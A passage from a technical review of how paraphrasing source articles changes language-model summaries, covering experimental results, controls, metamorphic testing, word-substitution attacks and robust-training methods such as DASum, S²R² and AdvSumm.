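| Llama-2-13B | −7.4 / −21.2 | −2.8 / −8.1 | −10.9 / −28.4 | −3.2 / −13.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | −8.8 / −23.7 | +16.2 / +13.0 | −15.4 / −37.0 | −6.6 / −24.1 |
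| Mistral-7B | −6.8 / −27.7 | −3.7 / −13.9 | −7.5 / −19.4 | −3.0 / −13.9 |
| Dolly-v2-7B | −13.8 / −31.7 | +0.7 / −3.6 | −39.6 / −50.3 | −21.9 / −13.2 |
| BART | −13.0 / −33.7 | −3.1 / −5.6 | −10.7 / −21.9 | −5.4 / −15.4 |
| PEGASUS | −14.1 / −34.6 | −3.0 / −4.8 | −12.3 / −22.7 | −8.8 / −22.4 |

BERTScore changed little by comparison. Apart from Dolly, no model lost as much as 1% on any dataset, and Mistral gained 2.1% on Reddit. Dolly lost 5.8% on CNN/Daily Mail, 7.1% on News and 18.8% on Reddit. Because even unrelated sentences get a fairly high raw BERTScore, worse summaries alone would be unlikely to cause an 18.8% drop. Empty or garbled outputs could cause one, but the paper doesn't show how often Dolly produced them.

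A second run used a temperature of zero and a tenth of each dataset. ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail fell again for all four language models, by 5.7% to 10.5%, so that result looks reliable. Results on the other datasets were less consistent between runs. On News, where a tenth is only 100 articles, Llama-2's ROUGE-1 fell by 10.9% in the main run but rose by 7.1% in the second. There are no confidence intervals for either run.

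Askari and colleagues conclude that BART is less robust than Llama-2 on every measure except ROUGE on News. Their figures don't quite support this, because Llama-2 also lost more ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L than BART on XSum. They attribute the clearest gap, on CNN/Daily Mail, to BART being a worse summariser in general. A simpler explanation is that CNN/Daily Mail references reuse a lot of the article's wording, so a model trained on them learns to copy, and any rewording of the article then appears in its summary.

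The PEGASUS result on XSum is also a check on Li and Liu's importance-ranked attack, which cut the same model's ROUGE on the same dataset by about 39% by rewording about four sentences. Here, rewording one sentence cut it by 3.0%, so rewording four would cut it by only about 12% even if each further sentence did as much damage as the first. Li and Liu chose their sentences by running PEGASUS itself, which should make their attack stronger, but probably not three times stronger.

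### What the controls establish

Two control experiments matter most, and both are available for Llama-2. One reworded the same number of randomly chosen other sentences, and the other reran the model on unedited articles:

| Change to the article | CNN/Daily Mail ROUGE-1 | CNN/Daily Mail ROUGE-2 | Reddit ROUGE-1 | Reddit ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant sentences reworded | −7.1% | −19.8% | −3.9% | −16.2% |
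| Random sentences reworded | −1.6% | −3.6% | −0.7% | −2.2% |
| Nothing (rerun) | −0.04% | −0.09% | −0.05% | −0.4% |

The first two rows come from 2,000 articles per dataset. Rewording the relevant sentences lowered ROUGE-1 four to six times as much as rewording others, so the drop depends on which sentences the rewriter changes and isn't a general reaction to edited text.

The rerun is weaker evidence than it looks because Llama-2 almost certainly wrote the same summaries both times. When it summarised the CNN/Daily Mail articles again, its average BERTScore changed by about 0.00000005%, which is rounding error. GPT-3.5's changed by 0.009%, nearly 200,000 times as much and a plausible amount for a model that samples its words. Dolly and Mistral show the same pattern as Llama-2.

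A fixed random seed would have this effect, because the model would then produce the same summary each time it was given the same article. The small changes in ROUGE could come from the scoring, since some ROUGE software estimates its averages by random resampling. If so, the rerun shows that the experiment is repeatable, but it doesn't measure how much Llama-2's summaries vary by chance. The random-sentence control is a better baseline because it includes that variation, since any edit to the article changes the sampling. Measured against this control, about 5.5 percentage points of the fall on CNN/Daily Mail remain to be explained.

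What remains open is whether the summaries lost content or, as discussed earlier, only words that the relevant sentences shared with the reference.

The differences between datasets suggest that much of the fall in ROUGE comes from losing wording that the articles share with the reference summaries. When the rewriter changed the three most relevant sentences in each XSum article, about 16% of the text, Llama-2's ROUGE-1 fell by 3.1%. On CNN/Daily Mail it fell by 7.1%, even though the rewriter changed at most about 11% of the sentences. The reference summaries can explain the larger fall, because those in CNN/Daily Mail stay much closer to the article's wording.

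The News results support the same conclusion. Rewording the closest sentence lowered ROUGE-1 by 10.6%, and rewording the three closest lowered it by only 11.2%. The one-sentence "summaries" in News are probably headlines, which the closest sentence may repeat almost word for word. However, the figures would be similar if the summariser normally took all its facts from that sentence and stopped doing so after the rewording.

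Askari and colleagues say they have released both versions of all the articles and summaries, so anyone could test this without running a summariser, by adding reworded references and repeating the scoring. If most of the fall in scores disappeared, that would mean the models had mostly kept the content.

### Which source sentences the summaries used

As a second argument that the models' behaviour changed, Askari and colleagues matched each summary sentence to its closest source sentence, before and after rewording, and plotted where in the article the matches fell. The plots differed, though less for Mistral than for the other models. Askari and colleagues concluded that the models had started to draw on different sentences and were losing important information.

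This evidence has the same weakness as the ROUGE scores, because TF-IDF matching depends on shared words. For example, the rewriter may replace the ordinary wording of a fact in sentence 2 with something more unusual, while the summary reports that fact in ordinary wording. The closest match may then be sentence 9, which mentions the same people, even though the model took the fact from sentence 2.

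Another doubt is that the shift in positions may depend on the sampling settings, since it was much smaller at temperature zero. Askari and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample normally makes two distributions look more different. A tester who wants to use the shift as evidence should match sentences by meaning and check some of the matches by hand.

### Ratings by a language model

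Askari and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade every summary from 1 to 5. If rewording had really made the summaries worse, these grades should have fallen. After rewording, the average grade fell in eight of the 16 combinations of model and dataset and rose in the other eight. The largest change was for Dolly on XSum, from 4.80 to 4.54. The other 15 changed by about 0.1 or less.

This result doesn't prove robustness, because the judge barely distinguished good summaries from bad ones and so can't be relied on to detect the effect of a few reworded sentences. All its average grades were between 4.19 and 4.81. It gave Dolly's summaries of the original Reddit posts 4.35, while human readers gave them 2.07 out of 5 for relevance.

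A third measure did fall on every dataset. It combines BERTScore with an entailment model, weighted at 0.3, that checks the summary against the reference. Llama-2's summaries lost 0.6% on CNN/Daily Mail, 1.2% on XSum, 3.2% on News and 23.5% on Reddit, where BERTScore alone fell by less than 0.1%. The entailment part subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, so the combined score may start low, which would make a small change a large percentage. The paper reports only the percentages.

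### Ratings by people

Askari and colleagues also recruited 22 unpaid graduate students to read XSum and Reddit summaries. Each student got up to 30 articles, with three summaries of each: the reference, the model's summary of the original article, and its summary of the reworded version. Three students covered each combination of model and dataset. They judged whether each summary was faithful and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

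The main result compares three summaries in each of eight cases. The summary of the reworded article was best in one case, the summary of the original in three, and the reference in four. The reference's wins are not evidence about the effect of rewording. Without the references, the summary of the reworded article wins three cases and the summary of the original wins five, one of them on a tie-break, which is close to an even split for only eight cases.

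The relevance ratings show where the difference comes from:

| Model and dataset | Reference | Original article | Reworded article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, XSum | 2.28 | 4.38 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5, Reddit | 2.82 | 4.40 | 3.92 |
| Llama-2, XSum | 2.38 | 3.68 | 3.59 |
| Llama-2, Reddit | 2.95 | 3.90 | 4.12 |
| Mistral, XSum | 3.34 | 2.80 | 2.87 |
| Mistral, Reddit | 3.27 | 2.22 | 1.95 |
| Dolly, XSum | 2.82 | 2.67 | 2.72 |
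| Dolly, Reddit | 3.62 | 2.07 | 2.04 |

GPT-3.5's human ratings fell by about half a point or more on both datasets. For the other three models, the average change across six cases was −0.01. There is therefore no sign in the ratings that rewording made Llama-2, Mistral or Dolly choose less important content, although a study this small could easily miss a modest effect. The ratings also don't cover CNN/Daily Mail, where ROUGE fell most consistently.

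The students judged only 52% to 63% of the XSum reference summaries faithful to the article, so a fall in ROUGE against those references is weak evidence of a worse summary.

### GPT-3.5 on XSum

In the study's oddest result, GPT-3.5's ROUGE scores on XSum rose after rewording, by 16.2% for ROUGE-1, 13.0% for ROUGE-2 and 11.4% for ROUGE-L. After the same rewording, the students' relevance ratings fell from 4.38 to 3.72 and their coherence ratings from 4.00 to 3.76.

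A change of model between the two sets of summaries is a likelier cause than the rewording, since it is hard to see how rewording one sentence could make a summary so much more like a reference written from the original. Askari and colleagues mention in an appendix that GPT-3.5 summarised the original articles in September 2023 and the reworded ones in December 2023, and that OpenAI updates its models regularly. In another appendix, they say they used "the November version". If that means November 2023, it can't have written the September summaries.

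An update could also explain why ROUGE and the readers disagreed. If the newer version wrote shorter, plainer sentences, its summaries would match XSum's brief references better but leave out details that readers had found useful. The students rated the relevance of these references at just 2.28, so a summary could easily get worse by becoming more like them. This is a guess, because nobody has reported the lengths of the two sets of summaries.

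At temperature zero the rise disappeared, and GPT-3.5 lost 3.4% of its ROUGE-1 on XSum, much like Llama-2 in the main run. Its losses on the other datasets shrank too:

| Dataset | Main run | Temperature zero | Rerun, nothing reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | −8.8% | −5.7% | +0.3% |
| XSum | +16.2% | −3.4% | +0.3% |
| News | −15.4% | −2.9% | +1.2% |
| Reddit | −6.6% | −2.0% | −2.4% |

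The second column is safer to use, as long as the same version of GPT-3.5 wrote both sets of summaries in that run. In that column, the fall in ROUGE-1 on Reddit is no larger than the change from simply asking GPT-3.5 again.

The three-month gap also makes the human ratings harder to interpret, because the only model whose summaries clearly became less relevant may have changed between the two sets. A tester who uses a commercial model should summarise both versions of each article on the same day, in random order, and record the exact model version.

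### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers have a general method for testing programs when nobody knows the correct output in advance. Metamorphic testing checks whether two outputs stand in the right relation to each other. If $f$ is the program, a metamorphic relation has the form

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x,x')\ \Rightarrow\ \mathcal{R}_o\big(f(x),f(x')\big).$$

If two inputs are related by $\mathcal{R}_i$, their outputs should be related by $\mathcal{R}_o$. In a paraphrase test, $\mathcal{R}_i$ means "$x'$ is a paraphrase of $x$" and $\mathcal{R}_o$ means "the two outputs are equivalent". The method needs no reference summary, so it avoids the problem of shared wording.

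*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), the largest such study of language models, collected 191 relations from earlier papers, including 17 that other researchers had used on summarisers. It then ran 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, in 561,267 tests. The tests covered answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two entities are related, but not summarisation.

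The paraphrase relation failed in 17% of its 23,262 tests, close to the 18% average for all the relations. In one case, GPT-4 correctly answered that a statement neither followed from a sentence nor contradicted it, but changed its answer to "entailment" after a paraphrase. When Cho and colleagues read 937 of the reported failures, however, they found that only about 60% were real. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), from the same group, attributes the false alarms to the ambiguity of language and describes them as hard to avoid.

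False alarms would probably be more common with summaries, since two summaries can differ and both be right. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, describe the tool behind these tests. It has the same four tasks built in, but a user can add summarisation by writing a new prompt in a settings file. Two of its defaults would then cause trouble:

- **The model under test also writes the paraphrases.** The user has to name a different rewriter in the settings.
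- **Two outputs count as equivalent only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8.** Unedited articles may fail that test. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, three small models each summarised one CNN/Daily Mail article 100 times. The average similarity between two summaries was 0.82 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.66 for Llama 3.2 3B.

The study may have measured similarity with a different embedding model from LLMORPH's, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that two of the three models would often fail a paraphrase test even if the article had not been reworded. The user should therefore set the threshold from reruns of unedited articles.

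*METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023), an earlier set of metamorphic tests, included summarisation among the six tasks on which it tested GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM and a compressed 7B version of Llama-2. A summarisation test failed if the average similarity between the sentences of the two summaries was below 0.6. Llama-2 failed 99% of the time.

None of the framework's 13 edits rewrites a sentence, so Llama-2's 99% failure rate isn't evidence about paraphrasing. The edits change characters, swap or add words, and remove or replace sentences. The framework also classes removing sentences as an edit that preserves meaning, which can't be right for a summariser if the removed sentence held a main point. There is also no figure for how often Llama-2 would fail the same threshold on an unedited article. A failure rate as high as 99% leaves very little room for the edits to have made any difference.

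Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, tested two newer models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, on sentiment analysis and summarisation. They used a genetic algorithm to find the combinations of METAL's edits that caused the most failures with the least computation. Two kinds of edit stood out across both models and both tasks. One changes how the text looks, for example by swapping characters for similar-looking ones. The other is a word-substitution attack that replaces words with synonyms that suit the context. Gemini's failure score, which gives less weight to failures where the edit changed the meaning, was 8.9% lower than Llama's.

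### Models from 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have measured how rewording an article changes the summaries that the leading models of 2025 or 2026 write, though several have done similar work.

In the closest study, *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) include paraphrasing among four kinds of edit in tests on summarisation datasets. They compare ways of training, using models they fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The results therefore don't show how an off-the-shelf chat model behaves. The 2026 follow-up by Thota and Nilizadeh gives no separate figure for paraphrasing, and Mujahid and colleagues paraphrased the summaries, not the articles.

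There is more evidence for questions with a fixed answer, where a change in accuracy is easy to interpret. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) tested Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on paraphrased multiple-choice science questions from ARC. Paraphrasing lowered the models' accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, although some answers changed from wrong to right.

*Brittlebench* (2026) covers larger models, including frontier commercial ones. Typing errors and odd spacing consistently lowered accuracy, by several points even for the largest models tested. Paraphrases did comparatively little harm and sometimes improved the scores of open-weight models. The commercial models, though more capable, were about as sensitive to edits overall as the open-weight ones.

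A current model's accuracy on reworded questions is weak evidence that paraphrasing an article would do little harm to its summary. Summaries should be more stable in one respect, because rewording a few sentences of an article leaves the rest intact, while rewording a question changes most of what the model reads. But a summariser also has to choose among many facts instead of finding one right answer. A small change in wording could alter that choice, which accuracy on questions doesn't measure.

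A proper test could use *perturber* (2026), a service that applies 68 kinds of edit, including paraphrasing, and leaves the choice of model and scoring to the user. It was built because researchers keep writing their own versions of the same edits, and small differences between those versions make results hard to compare. Its own runs use ARC questions, but testers could also send it sentences from news articles.

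The effect of rewording is hard to separate from the model's own variation. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* tested small models from recent families, and their summaries varied a great deal even when the articles were unedited. The study sampled 32 CNN/Daily Mail articles and generated 100 summaries of each. Between the best and worst summary of the same article, BERTScore differed by as much as 0.20 for Gemma, 0.21 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama. AlignScore, which measures factual consistency, covered almost its entire range from 0 to 1 in the worst case for each model.

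Those figures give an idea of the sample a tester would need. For one article, the standard deviation of Gemma's AlignScore was 0.29. The difference between two independent summaries then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times0.29\approx0.41$. If every article were like that one, a test with 100 articles and one summary of each version would have a margin of error of

$$1.96\times\frac{0.41}{\sqrt{100}}\approx0.08.$$

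A real fall of 0.05 would be undetectable. Generating ten summaries of each version would cut the margin of error to about 0.025, if rewording affected all the articles equally. Larger models' summaries may vary less, but a tester should measure that variation on the model being tested before rewording anything.

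## Making summarisers less sensitive to wording

Most attempts to make summarisers more robust train the model to produce the original article's summary from an altered version of the article. Only two of these methods, the retraining in Li's thesis and S²R² (2026), have results on paraphrased articles. DASum has been tested only on word swaps and typing errors. AdvSumm was designed to reduce bias in summaries and was not tested on reworded articles.

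### Retraining on attacked articles

In its simplest form, retraining adds attacked articles to the training set and keeps the original reference summaries. For an article $x$, its attacked version $x'$ and the reference $y$, the model learns to reduce

$$L=-\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x').$$

The second term teaches the model that two wordings lead to one summary, and it also discourages copying. If the rewritten article has "fatal infection" where the reference has "deadly virus", the loss is low only if the model treats the two as equivalent. A retrained model may therefore lose less ROUGE under attack because it has learned to return to the references' vocabulary, even if it chooses content no better than before.

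Li retrained PEGASUS on XSum with varying proportions of attacked articles. Performance improved moderately while these made up less than 30% of the training data, and got worse beyond that. Li also attacked the retrained models and found that they became more robust as the share rose from 0% to 40%, even though performance fell above 30%. Examples from all five attacks improved robustness, and those from the paraphrase attack helped most.

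This is weak evidence. Li shows the results only as charts, with ROUGE axes that run from 15 to 35. PEGASUS normally scores about 47.6 on XSum in ROUGE-1, so either the models in the charts were far worse than usual or the charts show another version of ROUGE, possibly ROUGE-2, where it scores about 25. Retraining PEGASUS on articles with randomly chosen sentences reworded would be a useful control for whether the attack's choice of sentences matters.

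If the paraphrases are unfaithful, retraining can also teach a summariser to make things up. If the reference summary in the Lake Enigma example mentioned the isolation that the rewriter dropped, training on the pair would reward the model for stating a fact its source no longer contains. Li didn't filter the paraphrases, so attacking a larger share of articles would produce more such pairs. That might explain part of the decline beyond 30%, but Li describes the decline for all five attacks together, some of which leave most facts unchanged.

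Yu and colleagues filtered their training data, but for question answering rather than summarisation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on difficult paraphrased questions that had been checked to preserve the original meaning, then tested it on eight new paraphrases of each question from each of several rewriters. The model became more consistent across wordings, including those from rewriters not used in training. It improved mainly by failing less often on questions it could already answer in some wordings, not by gaining new knowledge.

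Studies of models that score text disagree about how much paraphrase training helps with other edits. *reWordBench* (2025) covers reward models, which rate the answers of chat models. Its training method penalises a model for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores, and the resulting models were also more robust to other kinds of edit. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), paraphrase training gave weak and inconsistent gains, and it made rerankers, which reorder search results, more vulnerable to some simple edits and word swaps. Training on word swaps didn't reliably protect models against inserted text. A summariser that withstands word swaps may therefore still be sensitive to paraphrases.

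### SummAttacker and dual augmentation

*Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* uses its word-substitution attack, SummAttacker, to make training examples as well as tests. The attack has three steps:

1. **Find a vulnerable word.** As BART writes a summary, its attention weights determine how strongly it draws on each input token. The attack picks the word that contains the token with the highest weight, unless it names a person or place.
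2. **Propose substitutes.** BART then acts as a language model and predicts ten words that would fit in the same position. The attack filters out antonyms and function words such as "the".
3. **Choose the most harmful one.** If $\mathbf{e}(w)$ is the vector for word $w$, the attack replaces $w_i$ with

$$w'=\arg\max_{w}\ \cos\big(\mathbf{e}(w)-\mathbf{e}(w_i),\ -\nabla_{\mathbf{e}(w_i)}\log p(y\mid x)\big).$$

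Moving the vector along the negative gradient makes the reference summary less likely fastest, so the attack picks the substitute that moves the vector in the direction closest to that. It changes one word in each text from Gigaword, a collection of short news texts with headlines, and 5% of the tokens in each CNN/Daily Mail article, or about 35 in a 700-word article.

In 50 cases where the summary got worse, the new words were on average a quarter as common as the words they replaced. The substitutions also disturbed BART's decoder, and the disturbance grew from its first layer to its last. The remedy, DASum, therefore adds variety to both the input words and the decoder, which is why the method is called dual augmentation.

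For the input, DASum trains on the original and attacked articles with the same reference, and adds some typing errors. Inside the decoder, it works with blurred words. A decoder in training normally reads the earlier words of the reference summary. DASum also feeds it a blend of word vectors at each position, weighted by how likely the model thinks each word is. At a randomly chosen layer, it mixes the normal hidden vectors $\mathbf{h}$ with those from the blurred words, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$:

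$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}=0.7\,\mathbf{h}+0.3\,\hat{\mathbf{h}}.$$

A final term in the loss penalises the model if its predictions for the normal and altered versions differ. On attacked test articles, the scores were:

| Measure | Gigaword: BART | Gigaword: DASum | CNN/Daily Mail: BART | CNN/Daily Mail: DASum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 35.23 | 38.15 | 36.45 | 42.17 |
| ROUGE-2 | 15.64 | 18.53 | 12.29 | 18.06 |
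| BERTScore | 87.33 | 88.90 | 87.23 | 88.90 |
| QuestEval (question answering) | 22.37 | 28.17 | 19.76 | 27.14 |

BART's published ROUGE-1 on unattacked CNN/Daily Mail articles is 44.2, so DASum recovers most of the score lost to the attack. Attacks still lowered DASum's ROUGE-2 on Gigaword by 2.22 points. Its ROUGE-1 gain on Gigaword shrank by about half when the researchers left out the attacked articles, and by about a quarter when they left out the blurred words.

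The same attack produced both the training examples and the test articles, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with it. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only word-level edits, and that robustness to sentence-level changes is a separate matter.

Some of the substitutions also change the meaning. One replaces "government" with "party", and another turns a wildfire into a bonfire. Human raters gave the attacked texts 4.0 to 4.1 out of 5 for semantic correctness, against 4.4 for the originals, but a text can be semantically correct even if a substitution has changed its meaning.

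### Training on paraphrased articles

S²R² comes from Li and colleagues, whose 2026 study is separate from Li's thesis. They start from the idea that rewording often damages one part of a summary and leaves the rest alone, so a score for the whole summary can hide the damage. Their method splits the output at punctuation marks and matches the segments produced from the original article to those produced from the edited one. If $d_u$ is how far segment $u$ has drifted in meaning and $U$ is the number of segments, the added loss is

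$$L_{sem}=\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u}d_u+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{u}\exp(\beta d_u).$$

The first term is the average drift. The segments that drift most dominate the second term, increasingly so as $\beta$ grows. A further penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original.

They compared S²R² with two older methods of robust training, R3F and SMART. These are the results for BART on paraphrased articles:

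| Dataset and method | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in meaning (1 − BERTScore) | Share of words edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, R3F | 8.7% | 0.75 | 86% |
| CNN/Daily Mail, SMART | 1.8% | 0.42 | 88% |
| CNN/Daily Mail, S²R² | 0.6% | 0.45 | 89% |
| XSum, R3F | 5.5% | 0.59 | 90% |
| XSum, SMART | 2.6% | 0.40 | 76% |
| XSum, S²R² | 0.7% | 0.38 | 78% |

The last two columns compare the summaries from before and after the paraphrasing. With S²R², the summaries' average overlap with the references (ROUGE-L) barely changed, but the summaries themselves changed almost completely. On CNN/Daily Mail, turning one summary into the other would take edits equal to 89% of its words. S²R² was no better than SMART at preventing these changes. The BERTScores are probably rescaled, since two summaries of one article would be unlikely to score as low as 0.55 on the raw scale.

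For Mistral-7B on biomedical papers from PubMed, S²R² again gave a smaller change in ROUGE-L than SMART (9.0% against 22.2%) but a larger change in meaning (0.84 against 0.73). For T5 on the same papers, Li and colleagues mention a large fall in ROUGE after paraphrasing but leave that cell of the table blank.

The study's biggest gap is that it has no ordinary fine-tuned model for comparison. All three methods are meant to increase robustness, so the results rank them against each other without showing whether any beats normal training.

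### AdvSumm

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, alter vectors instead of words. Their method shifts the encoder's vectors $\mathbf{e}$ a little in the direction that most increases the loss:

$$\mathbf{e}'=\mathbf{e}+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{e}}\right).$$

The model then has to produce the original reference summary from $\mathbf{e}'$. This method needs no rewriter, so it can't introduce a bad paraphrase, although too large a shift could still destroy the meaning.

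One test changed people's names in articles and counted how often the summary gave someone the wrong nationality. Another measured emotionally loaded language in summaries of political news. The results for BART were:

| Training | Wrong nationality | ROUGE-1, XSum | Loaded language | ROUGE-1, political news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.61% | 43.45 | 2.09 | 45.94 |
| With back-translated articles | 3.96% | 41.91 | 2.17 | 46.51 |
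| AdvSumm | 1.76% | 40.02 | 0.92 | 43.01 |

The nationality result is more convincing than the loaded-language result, because the language score adds up the emotional strength of the words in a summary. A summary can therefore improve its score by containing less. When Gupta and colleagues made the shift ten times larger for another model, Flan-T5, loaded language fell to its lowest level, but ROUGE-1 dropped from 41.07 to 14.52.

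The back-translation row is the most relevant to rewording, because that model was trained on paraphrased articles with unchanged reference summaries. It made fewer nationality errors, so training on paraphrases can reduce a summariser's reliance on an irrelevant detail. AdvSumm keeps the same number of vectors in the same order, so it resembles a word swap more than a paraphrase. Nobody has shown that either method makes summaries more stable when an article is reworded.

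AdvSumm may also lower summary quality more than rewording does. It lowered BART's ROUGE-1 on unedited XSum articles by 7.9%, whereas rewording the most relevant sentence lowered ROUGE-1 by only 3.1% in the experiment by Askari and colleagues. AdvSumm also needs a separate encoder, so it would need changes to work on decoder-only models, the design behind many recent summarisers.

### Checks at the time of use

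People who use a commercial model can't retrain it, but they can paraphrase a document several times, summarise every version and compare the results. A claim that appears in only one summary, such as the curse on the Viking burial site, would stand out. No published study appears to have tested this method on summaries.

The closest evidence comes from question answering. In *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) had a model rephrase each question several times in one call and answer every version, then took the majority answer. Across six benchmarks, this raised the accuracy of Claude 4.5 Haiku by 1.8 percentage points over a single answer. Asking the same question repeatedly and voting gained only about half as much, so the rewording accounted for some of the improvement. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend four rephrasings, which means five calls instead of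 one.

Stronger models gained less. On a multilingual test, accuracy rose by 2.75 points for Haiku, 2.0 for the larger Sonnet and 0.25 for Opus, the largest. If the same is true of summaries, the newest models would benefit little.

Voting doesn't carry over directly, because two good summaries rarely match. Kozodoi and colleagues note that summarisation would need another way to combine outputs. One candidate is to keep the summary most similar to all the others:

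$$\hat{s}=\arg\max_{s_i}\sum_{j\ne i}\text{sim}(s_i,s_j).$$

*Multi2* (2025) combines summaries in other ways, including voting and having a model merge them into one. It reports better summaries, but it varies the prompt while keeping the documents unchanged.

With four paraphrases, the check would take about seven calls: one to write the paraphrases, five to summarise them and the original, and one to compare the summaries. These calls would take more computation than the same number for a question, because a document is much longer. For a 700-word article and 60-word summaries, the models would write about 2,800 words of paraphrases and 300 words of summaries, over 50 times as much text as a single summary.

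Paraphrasing also can't restore anything an attacker has already removed. Comparing every claim in one summary with the original article takes only one extra call and should also catch the curse. It wouldn't reveal that the summary had left out an important fact, but using several versions might. A test of this idea should compare it with five summaries of the unedited article, since some of the benefit may come from summarising more than once.

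### Ignoring differences that matter

Training a summariser to give the same summary when an article is reworded pushes it slightly towards giving the same summary for every article, so it could also start to miss real changes in content or emphasis. Stability tests alone would not detect this, because a summariser that wrote the same summary for every article would pass them.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found this effect in classifiers. They trained two models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, while randomly swapping words for synonyms. They then attacked the models with synonyms, which shouldn't change the answer, and antonyms, which usually should:

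| Model and training | Fooled by synonyms | Missed an antonym | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, normal | 36.6% | 57.5% | 84.0% |
| BERT, synonym swaps | 10.6% | 63.3% | 83.8% |
| RoBERTa, normal | 30.9% | 55.9% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa, synonym swaps | 10.0% | 67.2% | 86.2% |

BERT's ordinary accuracy barely changed, so a standard test wouldn't have revealed the problem. A milder form of adversarial training avoided the trade-off, cutting BERT's synonym errors to 21.7% without making it miss more antonyms. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MPAT*, call the danger "over-defensiveness". They report that training classifiers on paraphrased phrases and synonyms improved resistance to attacks with no loss of ordinary accuracy. But BERT's results show that a model can keep its ordinary accuracy and still be over-defensive.

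DASum's developers present one example as a success, but it looks like the same problem in a summariser. After the attack changed "wildfire" to "bonfire", DASum still wrote that winds had pushed a "wildfire" towards a ski area. That matches the original story but not the article DASum received. A reader would want the summary to report what the article says, even if the article is odd.

Emphasis is harder to protect than facts. Two versions that differ only in emphasis, like the earlier pair about job cuts and profits, may need different summaries, but DASum and S²R² would both penalise the model for treating them differently. An entailment filter wouldn't remove such pairs. Training only on synonym edits that keep the clause order would avoid most of them, but would also leave out the larger changes that make paraphrases difficult.

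Chen and colleagues propose training on both synonym and antonym changes. The training pulls the model's internal vectors for a sentence and its synonym version together, and pushes those for the antonym version away. BERT then missed 34.3% of antonyms, far fewer than after normal training, and synonyms fooled it 25.7% of the time.

For a summariser, the equivalent would be to add articles with a changed number, a reversed outcome or a different emphasis, each with a new reference summary to match. Even without retraining, a tester can use such articles to check that the summaries change when they should.
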